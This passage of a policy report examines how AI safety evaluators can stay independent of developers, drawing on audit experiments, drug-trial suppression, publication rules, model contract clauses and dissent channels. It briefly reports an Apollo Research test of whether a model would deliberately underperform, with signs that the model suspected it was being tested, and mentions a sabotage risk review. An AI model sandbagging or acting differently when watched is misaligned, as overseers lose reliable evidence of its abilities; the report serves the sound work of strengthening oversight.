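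Developers do not routinely exaggerate their scores either. Epoch AI compared companies' reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own tests of the same models, and most matched closely. Companies have good reason to report these scores accurately, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. The result is less reassuring about unreleased models because fewer people can test them.

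The FrontierMath contract did the most damage through secrecy and unequal access. OpenAI could practise on a test that its competitors could not see, and the people who wrote the test had no chance to decide whether to help it do so. If Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding and access at the start, contributors could have refused to take part and readers could have judged the o3 score with that in mind.

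### Refusing payment but needing access

Some evaluators, such as METR, avoid part of the problem by refusing developers' money. OpenAI attributes such refusals to an assessor's "organizational philosophy", but does not say which assessors decline its payments. Brundage and colleagues say most assessment organizations rely on a mix of donations and company payments.

The free usage that METR accepts is less tempting than cash, because an evaluator cannot pay salaries with it. But a long test of an AI agent can use a lot of computing, and an evaluator that cannot afford the test at full price can run it only with the developer's help. A donor could pay for the usage if the model is public, but not if it is unreleased and the developer refuses to sell access.

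Refusing a fee therefore helps most when the evaluator could do the work without the company's cooperation. In Gujarat, the law already required plants to submit audits, so once the researchers took away the plants' choice of auditor and control of the fee, the plants had little leverage left. An AI developer that pays nothing can still decide whether to invite the evaluator back. Brundage and colleagues add that the press may criticize a company when an evaluator reveals a safety incident, which gives the evaluator another reason to be lenient.

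Two cases from 2026 suggest that evaluators do not always lose access after criticizing a company. Anthropic let METR assess its research in October, five months after METR publicly criticized one of the company's risk reports. OpenAI twice invited investigators back after they questioned its data on the Hugging Face break-in.

Both cases involved well-known evaluators, and dropping them might have caused more bad publicity than their reports did. A small evaluator would have less protection. The developer might not answer its next request, and could truthfully say that it was busy or had found someone more suitable. A developer can also favour lenient evaluators without dropping anyone, by giving them earlier access or more of the work.

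An evaluator can come to depend on a company it works closely with, even when everyone behaves well. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 employees. If it has not grown much, the six people it agreed to place inside OpenAI that November are about a third of its staff. An organization that commits so many people to one company would have a lot to lose by falling out with it, whoever pays their salaries.

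### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a large developer to avoid scrutiny altogether. But Gujarat had required yearly audits for more than a decade before the experiment, and they were still unreliable. If developers in Illinois can choose, pay and replace their auditors, the auditors will have a similar reason to be lenient. Regulators could test for leniency with repeat checks like Gujarat's.

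Under the European Union's code of practice, the duty to use outside evaluators continues after a model goes on sale. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

The duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified evaluators. This exception is reasonable, because an incompetent evaluation could be worse than none. But the exception could also become a loophole, since a company that dislikes the available evaluators has a reason to call them unqualified. It would be safer if a regulator kept a list of qualified evaluators and a company had to explain why it could not use any of them.

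### Pools, assignment and rotation

A *pooled levy* would require developers to pay into a common fund, which would pay evaluators regardless of their findings, as in Gujarat. The amounts need not be large. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year, the fund would receive about twice CAISI's annual funding.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay for evaluations. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a strong reason to want an accurate evaluation. It has less reason to want the results published, because a finding its competitors have not seen helps it set better prices. A law that relied on insurers to pay would still need to require publication.

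A pool only deals with payment. If developers could still pick their evaluators, a lenient evaluator would get more work from the pool than a strict one. So someone else has to choose, and a regulator is the obvious candidate. But governments have their own favourites and enemies among AI companies, so it would be better for the regulator to draw evaluators at random from a published list than to choose one for each case. The developer could object to an evaluator with a real conflict of interest, such as a contract with a rival, but not to one with a reputation for being strict.

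Rotation, which requires a company to change evaluators every few years, is a weaker remedy. Gujarat's three-year limit applied throughout the experiment, and auditors under the old rules still filed false reports. An auditor about to lose one client still needed a reputation for leniency to attract the next. Rotation also wastes knowledge, because each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where such learning takes time, as it does in financial auditing. For AI, a fixed term of perhaps three years would make sense, provided the developer could not shorten it or extend it as a reward.

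Disclosing funding is the cheapest remedy and could begin immediately. The disclosure should cover fees, free computing, who owns the test and who saw the questions early, since access mattered at least as much as money in the FrontierMath dispute. But disclosure does not stop an evaluator from being lenient, and it helps only if readers act on it. Oostrom notes some evidence that doctors discount trials funded by drug companies, but the studies of how trial results affect prescriptions did not look at who had paid for the trials.

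### Too few evaluators

Assigning auditors worked in Gujarat partly because there were plenty of them. The study involved 42 audit firms in its first year, and more of them wanted the work than the researchers needed, probably because it paid better than usual. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water, but they warned that these figures depended on strong assumptions.

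Far fewer people can evaluate AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The AI Evaluator Forum began with eight members. Many evaluators also specialize. For example, SecureBio studies biological risks, and Transluce examines models' internal workings. If only one or two organizations can test for a particular danger, choosing an evaluator at random achieves very little.

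Steady money from a levy would help evaluators hire and train more people, but they would have to compete with developers for many of the same researchers. In the meantime, strict rules on independence could exclude some of the best candidates. An engineer who spent years building a company's safeguards may know better than anyone where they are weak, but may also own shares in the company or hope to return to it. That engineer could reasonably advise an audit after selling the shares, as long as someone who has never worked for the company leads the team and the report discloses the connection.

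## Which publication rules prevent suppression

A sponsor with a veto in its contract can block publication even when the researcher has no stake in the result. A drug company used such a veto to keep a study of thyroid drugs by Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, unpublished until 1997. Medical journals and lawmakers later introduced rules to stop sponsors from suppressing research, and most of those rules could be adapted to AI evaluations.

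### The thyroid study

Synthroid, a synthetic thyroid hormone, dominated a US market worth $600 million a year. Its maker, Flint Laboratories, claimed that rival versions acted differently in the body, and in 1987 it approached Dong to prove it. She must have looked like a safe choice, because a year earlier she had published a letter recommending Synthroid and one other brand. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) tells the story from the viewpoint of a deputy editor at JAMA, the medical journal that eventually published her study.

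Dong's contract barred her from releasing her data "without written consent" from the company. The university prohibited such clauses. It allowed sponsors 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if they were applying for a patent. But at the time it did not require a central office to check research contracts, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

By the end of 1990, her results showed that Synthroid and three rivals were equivalent. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study, listing scores of supposed flaws and complaining to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems.

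JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on January 25, 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date because a university lawyer had told her that UCSF would not defend the researchers if Boots sued. Boots was trying to sell its drug business, which BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion and made part of its subsidiary Knoll. In July, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data in a journal that one of them helped to edit. They reached the opposite conclusion and did not credit the researchers who had done the study.

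The Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute in April 1996. In November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Knoll that it had promoted Synthroid illegally, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed to publication that month, and JAMA published the paper in April 1997 with its content unchanged.

Dong's team estimated that switching patients to the alternatives could save $356 million a year. At that rate, the delay of more than six years cost over $2 billion, the same figure the Los Angeles Times (1997) gave for the cost to consumers. Knoll apologized for blocking the paper. That August, the company reached a tentative settlement with a group of plaintiffs, according to the Daily Bruin (1997), a student newspaper.

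Knoll's president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have endangered patients. The study did have limits. Average levels of one important hormone were similar on all four drugs, but individual patients' levels differed, which might matter to someone switching drugs. That was a good reason to publish the company's criticism next to the paper, as JAMA did, but not to withhold the paper.

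### The rules medicine adopted

In 2001, editors from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), including those of JAMA, The Lancet and The New England Journal of Medicine, issued a joint statement, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. They would no longer review or publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. A sponsor could still review the manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to protect its patents. Authors had to disclose the sponsor's role, and many of the journals would ask the responsible author to sign a statement that he or she had controlled the decision to publish.

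The ICMJE editors had leverage because a paper in a leading journal helps to sell a drug. Individual researchers had very little. By 2000, commercial research firms received 60 per cent of drug companies' research grants in the United States, and university scientists accepted bad terms because they knew the sponsor could go elsewhere. The editors also warned that governments might censor research they sponsored, especially if it seemed to contradict current policy.

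A ban on vetoes does not help if a study never appears. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit over suppressing trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children, as Sim and Detmer (2005) recount in *Beyond Trial Registration*. Since 2005, the ICMJE's journals have required researchers to enter a trial in a public registry before the first patient joins, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* Outsiders then know that the trial existed even if its results are never published.

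A 2007 US law went further by requiring sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. They must do this whether or not a journal accepts the paper. Those who don't comply risk a public notice, fines and the loss of federal grants, as the law firm McDermott explains in *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*.

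### How well the rules work

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 647 trials with industry involvement. Ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86 per cent) gave the company the right to block or at least review a manuscript.

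That figure does not show how common vetoes were, because the wording was so ambiguous that the researchers had to count vetoes and review together. The journal editors did not object to review alone. The protocols also date from around the time of the 2001 statement, so they cannot show how contracts changed after it.

The same study found that, among 268 published trials whose agreement the researchers could read, 197 articles (74 per cent) did not mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that the company had placed no limits on publication, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained some. An AI evaluator that wants readers to believe it was free to publish should therefore print the text of the contract clause.

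The reporting law has worked only partly. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials that owed results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41 per cent of these trials on time and 64 per cent in total, leaving 1,523 with no results on the site. The paper estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but found no record that the agency had imposed any.

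Deliberate concealment probably explains only some of the gaps. Companies were more likely than universities to report on time, and the US government's own trials had the worst record, at 31 per cent. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible. Some results are reported outside registries. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached their main completion date between 2014 and 2017. It found that 46 per cent had results in a registry, but 81 per cent had reported results somewhere within five years.

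The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6 per cent of the trials highly likely to fall under the law still had no results on the site. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. According to Wicks and Clissold, the FDA had issued only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. The missing share is lower than the 36 per cent in the 2019 study, but the two analyses selected trials differently, so the share may not have fallen.

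Still, anyone can now count the missing trials, because sponsors had to register them. Nobody can make a similar count of AI evaluations.

### Registering evaluations before they start

An evaluator could post a short entry in a public register before testing begins. It would name the evaluator, the developer, the funder, the danger under study and the planned report date. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports describe the claim under test, the exact system, the computing budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities and the checks for misleading results. The entry could also include the evaluator's plans for most of these without revealing the test questions.

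A register would make selective publication visible, because readers could count the evaluations that never produced a report. They could also see some narrowing of scope, such as a plan to test for biological and hacking risks followed by a report on hacking alone. If CAISI had kept such a register, the public would know how many evaluations of American models it had begun since June 2026, though not what it had found. But a register can't show questions that the developer ruled out before anyone wrote the entry.

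Registration could also reveal that a secret model exists, so the entry could use a codename until the model's release, as METR already does among its own staff. A harder problem is that some developers may take part only if they can withdraw without public disclosure, as METR's 2026 pilot allowed. That may have been a reasonable concession for a first attempt, but as a permanent rule it would let companies avoid every unwelcome report.

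Someone also has to enforce registration. Medical journals can reject an unregistered trial, but AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites. Developers like to cite outside tests in their system cards, so regulators could enforce registration by refusing to count unregistered tests as independent evidence. The European Union has an opportunity to write such a rule. In June 2026, its AI Office asked experts what independence requirements outside evaluators should meet, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

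### Limits on review and redaction

Dong needed written consent to publish, and OpenAI's standard terms for outside testers also require written approval. Under either arrangement, a sponsor can block a report by not answering. A better contract would give the developer a fixed time to object, treat silence after that as consent, and not let new objections extend the deadline. With a 30-day limit, Dong's team could have sent its paper to a journal years earlier, no matter how many flaws Boots listed.

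A thirty-day review period is generous for AI findings. Medical sponsors need that time partly to file patents, and METR gave AI companies only a week's notice of its pilot report. If a developer releases the model during the review period, the period should end that day, because customers need the finding by then.

The contract should also list the permitted grounds for redaction. Reasonable grounds are details that would help someone cause serious harm, unfixed security flaws, trade secrets and private individuals' personal information. Embarrassment and "missing context" should not be grounds, since the developer can supply context in a reply. The report should mark each redaction and give the reason for it.

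METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how an outsider can check such reasons. METR examined five redactions, considering their scope, Anthropic's stated justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text was relevant to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR accepted that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat and that the public would learn little from them. But it thought that Anthropic could safely release part of one passage, and that it should have cited operational security as well as "public safety" when labeling another.

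Published reports need to mark everything that a developer removes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note in the text. METR was also slow to contest redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. If the contract required a mark for every redaction, an evaluator would not have to risk its relationship with a developer by asking for one.

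### A log of changes and a right of reply

Unlike a redaction, a reworded sentence isn't visible to readers as a change. So the report should include a log of every request to change the finding, its stated confidence or its limits, along with the evaluator's answer. This would expose the rewording, and a developer might hesitate to make a request that would be published.

METR's Opus 4.6 review contains something close to such a log. It marks places where private information from Anthropic led METR to drop or soften a criticism. For example, METR lacked information about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power, and had rated this problem "significant". It lowered the rating to "minor" after Anthropic supplied more details. The review also discloses that Anthropic's automated check failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that people then looked at those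 tasks. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic influenced the review and judge whether that influence was justified.

Engineers might stop sending frank corrections if every comment were published in full. A brief summary would be enough for corrections of wrong dates and misread logs, but requests for changes that would affect the conclusion should appear in full.

A developer that still disagrees should be able to publish a reply beside the finding, but the finding must appear too. For nearly two years, readers of the medical literature could find the company's analysis of Dong's data but not hers. To prevent this, a contract could require the developer to quote the evaluator's finding in full whenever it describes the evaluation in a system card. The evaluator's text, much like the IPCC's underlying reports, would then not be subject to negotiation over the summary.

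### Publishing the conclusion alone

When nearly all the evidence has to stay secret, the evaluator can publish the finding without the details behind it. Developers and officials could then no longer use one dangerous paragraph as a reason to withhold a whole report.

An evaluator that publishes only its conclusion still has to state its confidence and the limits of the test. Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead the company to restrict it. The model answered correctly, but Apollo found signs in 52 per cent of those samples that it suspected a test, compared with none in a control condition. OpenAI reported both results. If it had published only the first, its statement would have been true, but readers would have trusted it too much.

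Readers can't check a conclusion published without its evidence, so it deserves less weight than a full report unless a second evaluator has seen that evidence and confirmed the conclusion.

### Model clauses

The following clauses are an illustration and don't come from an existing contract.

1. Before testing begins, the evaluator enters the evaluation in a public register. If the developer ends the work early, the evaluator may publish what it has found so far.
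2. The developer has 30 days from receiving the draft to object. This period ends early if it releases the model. Silence counts as consent.
3. The developer may ask for the removal of details that would materially help someone cause serious harm, disclose a trade secret or identify a private individual. It may also ask the evaluator to hold back an unrepaired security flaw for up to 90 days after publication. The evaluator marks every gap and states the ground.
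4. Only the evaluator may change the finding, including its stated confidence and limits.
5. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, a referee whom they chose before testing rules within seven days. The disputed detail stays out until then, but the rest of the report appears on time.
6. The report includes a log of requests to change the finding and a reply from the developer of up to 500 words.
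7. If the details must stay secret, the evaluator publishes the finding alone. A developer that considers even the finding dangerous must tell the referee by day 20. If the referee agrees, the evaluator sends the unaltered finding to officials named in the contract, and the register shows that it exists.
8. The developer will not sue the evaluator or cut off its current access over a report that follows these clauses.

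Clause 7 covers the rare case in which a single sentence would point people towards a weapon. The public would know that a finding existed and that somebody other than the developer had agreed to withhold it, but would not learn what the finding was.

### An invented dispute, day by day

Suppose these clauses had covered the hypothetical evaluation described at the start of this report. In that evaluation, a model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks on company networks, and the evaluator concluded with moderate confidence that the model could help an unskilled attacker break into a poorly defended company. The dispute below is also hypothetical.

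| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the draft to the developer and enters the release date, day 30, in the register. |
| 5 | The developer's engineers show that a server crash ended one of the four failed attacks. The evaluator repeats that attack and the model fails again, so the count stays at 6. |
| 12 | The developer claims a hazard. It wants to remove two paragraphs on how the model beat an active defence, and also the sentence about unskilled attackers. It asks the evaluator to open with "1 of 4 attacks on networks with active defences" instead. |
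| 14 | The evaluator offers to cut the exact commands from the two paragraphs but refuses the other requests and logs them. The developer goes to the referee. |
| 21 | The referee has read the full draft. She rules that the two paragraphs reveal an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, so they stay out for now, and the evaluator alerts the software's maker. The sentence about unskilled attackers stays in, because it gives nobody a method. |
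| 27 | The developer submits its reply, which argues that tests against active defences are more realistic. |
| 30 | The evaluator publishes the report with its finding unaltered, a marked gap, the log and the reply. |
| 120 | The evaluator restores the two paragraphs. |

The referee does not rule on the request to open with "1 of 4", because the evaluator decides what to emphasize. The developer can still make its point in the reply.

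If the developer had waited until day 29 to object to the two paragraphs, the report would have appeared the next day without them, and the referee would have ruled on the objection afterwards. A late objection can therefore delay a detail but not the finding. If the developer had released the model on day 10, the report would have been due that day. That deadline gives a company that wants a full review a reason to share the model early.

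The referee would be hard to find. Rennie had trouble finding thyroid experts with no financial ties to the company to review Dong's paper, and far fewer people can judge an AI hazard. A standing panel would help, with members drawn from universities and security research and paid from a common fund. Even then, some disputes would need an expert who had once worked for one of the developers, and the report should disclose that.

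### Ways round the rules

Clause 8 protects the evaluator's current access, but a developer that disliked a report could comply with every clause and still hire a less critical evaluator next time. The register would at least let outsiders notice if a developer repeatedly dropped its critics, and access agreements lasting several years would weaken the threat of being replaced.

Evaluators can also act together, as the journal editors did. If METR refused to give a developer a veto over publication and a competitor agreed to, the developer could choose the competitor. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires them to disclose limits on publication. A stricter version could bar evaluators who adopt it from accepting a veto. Developers would have to either give up the veto or use evaluators whom few people trusted. This would work only if most of the capable evaluators adopted the stricter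 version, and a small one that needed the money might not.

A developer could also avoid the register by calling an evaluation a "pilot" or an "informal exercise", or by doing the test itself. In the California study, 36 per cent of trials had not been registered before they began, even though the journals had required it for years. Regulators could define an evaluation broadly, but they could not stop a company from running private tests and hiring an outside evaluator only once it knew the results. That is a reason to ask developers for the results of their own tests too.

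Exaggerated claims of danger would be easier to handle. The referee would reject the weak ones, the log would record them, and a company that repeatedly lost such disputes would find later ones harder to win.

The American experience with clinical trial results suggests that a duty to publish does little if nobody enforces it. A right to publish depends less on a regulator, because the evaluator can post the report itself after the 30 days. A developer that wants to stop it has to go to court, probably in public. But the evaluator must be able to afford the court case. UCSF's rules supported Dong, but she still withdrew her paper when the university would not defend her. Evaluators should therefore have a lawyer check every contract before signing, and arrange insurance or a shared defence fund in advance.

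These rules would not stop a government from classifying a result. A contract can't override secrecy law, and an evaluator who published anyway could go to prison. If the register entry was already public, people would at least know that a finding existed, and lawmakers could require officials to release an unclassified conclusion or explain to a court why they could not. But a government could classify the evaluation before anyone registered it, so only the people who had worked on it would know it existed.

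## Whether dissent channels protect evaluators who object

A good contract can stop a developer from rewriting an evaluator's report, but it doesn't help a scientist whose own managers soften the finding first. A private evaluator's managers may want to keep a developer's goodwill, and those at a government institute may want to please a minister. A *dissent channel* gives the scientist a formal way to record the disagreement and get an answer. Without one, the scientist's main choices are to give in or go public, as Rick Piltz did over the White House's edits to climate reports.

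*Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compared dissent channels at six US agencies. Some channels only make sure that leaders hear a dissent, while others require the agency to investigate the dispute and rule on it.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, created its dissent channel in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a *differing professional opinion*. An employee who objects to a draft uses a separate procedure called *non-concurrence*, and can still file a differing professional opinion after the document is issued.

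NRC (2023) set out the steps as they stood before a revision in March 2026:

1. The filer normally discusses the problem with managers first, then submits a form explaining the agency's position, what is wrong with it and what could happen if nothing changes. Contractors may file too. Anyone who wants to stay unnamed can ask a manager to act as a go-between.
2. A program manager checks that the case qualifies and may try to settle it informally.
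3. A panel, usually of three, reviews the case. One member normally comes from a list the filer supplies. The chair can't be the filer's boss or boss's boss, and usually works in another office.
4. The panel and the filer try to agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then examines records, interviews staff and writes a report. It is not supposed to consider the filer's motives or qualifications.
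5. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and may reject the panel's conclusions.
6. An employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. A contractor can't appeal.

The weakness is in the fifth step, because the panel is fairly independent but the person who decides is often responsible for the position being challenged. The Department of Energy has a better rule. According to POGO, a decision-maker there needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations.

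The NRC's publication rules have a similar flaw. The filer can ask the agency to release the case file, with or without the filer's name, but the same decision-maker has the final say on which parts to release. The public can also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act. In one 2017 case, publication was quick. The panel reported on June 5, the director decided on June 28, and the NRC released the file on July 21, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*.

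Two of the NRC's other rules would suit AI evaluations well, because they let readers of a document learn about an objection without having to search for it. When staff send the commissioners a document that someone has formally disputed, they must attach the case file. When the agency asks for public comment on a document, its notice must mention any published dissent about that document.

### What filing achieved

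Between 2010 and 2018, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) filed a little over three differing opinions a year and almost 15 non-concurrences. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) gives no overall success rate, but found that changed policies, clearer rules and commendations for the filer were not uncommon. In 2019, for example, an employee objected to the agency's position on reactor fuel. The first decision went against the employee, but after an appeal the NRC clarified its policies, and its top staff official wrote that the filing had led to "several important changes".

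The small number of filings is hard to interpret. Staff may be settling most disputes informally, or they may be afraid to file. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) concluded that the number could rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so couldn't measure success. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. People who had filed mainly worried about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided cases mainly worried about how much time it took.

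Most cases from 2005 to 2013 took 200 to 300 days, though the target was 120. The 2023 rules allowed 135 working days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, or about ten months. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, called for faster decisions and more ways to settle a case without escalating it. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the March 2026 revision was meant to cut the time spent on each case significantly.

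Even the official targets would be much too slow for AI. At the pace of OpenAI's recent releases, two more models could come out before a dispute about one is settled. A hurried panel may miss the technical point that made the filer object. But a dispute over one sentence in an evaluation is usually narrower than a dispute over reactor safety, and a reviewer who already knows the field could often settle it within a week.

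Every filer who responded to a 2016 survey said that using the channel had led to negative consequences, such as changed duties or exclusion from meetings. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three differing opinions, wrote that he was left out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's leading expert. Troy Pruett, a senior manager who also filed one, said that executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs".

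The survey was small because few people had used the channel, and it measured what filers believed had happened to them. The NRC's own study of reprisals, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. It also found that fear of reprisal might stop staff from raising concerns. An employee who loses a training course after filing, and the colleagues who hear about it, may never learn whether the two were connected.

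### The State Department's private channel

The State Department has the federal government's oldest dissent channel. Department leaders set it up during the Vietnam War, when they lacked accurate reports from the field and leaks were increasing. The first instructions, in November 1971, emphasized that dissent should stay "in-house", at least at first, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association. The head of a staff forum objected that nobody would have to act on the dissents. In 1972, the department made the Secretary of State's policy planning staff responsible for acting on them, and it still is.

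A diplomat can use the dissent channel to send a message past every layer of management. The channel covers foreign policy and excludes most personnel complaints. The sender usually gets a reply within 60 days, but it may just restate existing policy. No panel investigates, and there is no formal appeal.

An older edition of the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* describes dissent messages and their authors' identities as "a most sensitive element" of internal deliberation. This secrecy lets diplomats write frankly but also hides warnings that the public might need. In 1974, Thomas Boyatt dissented over US policy towards Cyprus, where a coup and a Turkish invasion killed thousands. When a House committee subpoenaed his memo, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded it to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material. The department published the memo more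 than 30 years later, and only after losing a lawsuit.

Secrecy has not reliably protected dissenters. In 1978, a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, for using the dissent channel. The board removed several bad ratings from Purcell's file but did not punish the ambassador. In 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. After it leaked, the White House press secretary said that they "should either get with the program or they can go".

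This channel would be a poor model for evaluators. Elected leaders are entitled to choose a foreign policy that their diplomats dislike, so it may be enough that they hear the objection. A manager isn't entitled to choose what a test found, so if an evaluator says that the evidence supported a deleted sentence, someone needs to check the evidence and rule on the objection.

### Scientific integrity rules and the EPA chemists

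Scientific integrity policies deal with altered findings more directly. In December 2010, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told federal agencies to write such policies and barred press officers from asking scientists to change their findings. In 2021, President Biden required agencies to put a senior career employee in charge of the policies. *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026) explains that the policies prohibited political appointees from altering, suppressing or hiding research for political, financial or personal reasons. A scientist could therefore complain about the kind of editing Philip Cooney had done, and a career official would normally oversee the complaint.

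The EPA had one of these policies, but it did not protect a group of the agency's chemical assessors. The EPA must review a new chemical before a company can make it, normally within 90 days. In 2021, the assessors complained to the agency's inspector general, with help from the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. They said managers had deleted hazards from their assessments or pressed them to do so, and had treated them badly when they objected.

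In September 2024, the inspector general concluded that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists, including through worse performance reviews. These reports dealt with how managers had treated the scientists, so they did not settle whether each disputed assessment was wrong. Managers can have good reasons to overrule an assessor, for example if the assessor relied on a weak comparison with another chemical. But they can write down those reasons and leave the assessor's view in the file.

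The EPA scientists' work closely resembled a pre-release AI evaluation. A company was waiting to sell a product, the review had a short deadline, and outsiders often couldn't see the confidential data. The scientists waited more than three years for the retaliation findings. A company could have put a chemical with a disputed assessment on the market long before then.

### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

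On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It revoked the Biden-era integrity policies and told agencies to return to those in force on January 19, 2021, while the White House science office prepared new guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). The order asks for science that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest, aims few scientists would oppose. It also tells agencies to allow for dissenting views.

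The order mainly changed who judges complaints, by putting a "senior appointee" at each agency in charge of enforcement. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that this official can decide when findings need to be "corrected" and can discipline the people responsible. FABBS also pointed out that the order contains nothing about preventing political interference before a finding is released.

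A scientist who accuses one political appointee of altering a finding must now take the complaint to a process run by another. That appointee could handle the complaint fairly, and career officials did not save the EPA chemists from retaliation. But the appointee could also decide that the original finding was the error and use the process against the scientist.

The Commerce Department's research rules should cover CAISI's staff as they cover other NIST scientists. But Commerce has dropped its commitment to protect data against suppression, so a CAISI scientist whose report was never published would find it harder to say which rule was broken.

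### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, usually by letting them sue or complain to a regulator if their employer punishes them. Most are poorly suited to disputes about evaluation findings, because softening the wording of a finding is rarely illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier AI developers' employees if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law itself, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

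Earlier versions would have covered contractors and some advisers, but the final text protects only employees. Someone from METR who tests a model inside Anthropic isn't covered, nor is someone from Apollo Research working at OpenAI. These outsiders may know as much about a danger as the company's own safety team.

| Law | Developers' staff | Outside evaluators | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
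| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | No | No |
| US laws on federal employees and contractors | No | Staff of federal contractors, for abuses or dangers connected with the contract | Yes, for lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific public danger |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees | People working as independent contractors | Left mainly to existing law |
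| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | Probably, if they learned of the breach through their work | Yes, in national public bodies |

The one protection that fits government testers in the United States is a 2012 law covering federal employees who disclose the censorship of research or technical information. It applies only if they reasonably believe that the censorship involves lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or abuse, or creates a substantial and specific danger to the public. Deleting a warning that a model can help build a weapon might meet that standard, but changing "moderate confidence" to "low confidence" probably wouldn't. The law also doesn't allow anyone to give classified material to a newspaper.

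It is also unclear whether US federal law protects employees who use a dissent channel. The law protects those who exercise a formal appeal, complaint or grievance right, but the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, told POGO that nobody had tested whether that includes using a dissent channel. British law protects workers, including civil servants, who disclose certain dangers and breaches of the law. UK AISI's staff therefore have some protection, though official secrecy limits what they can disclose.

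Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it has not become law. It would protect people who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a serious danger. It would also cover independent contractors, which would help a researcher whom a developer hires directly. It might not cover an employee of an evaluation nonprofit that takes no money from the developer.

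The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's provider can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches. The directive covers more people than SB 53 because it includes the self-employed and contractors' staff. However, the tool sends reports to a regulator and doesn't get an evaluator's original conclusion published.

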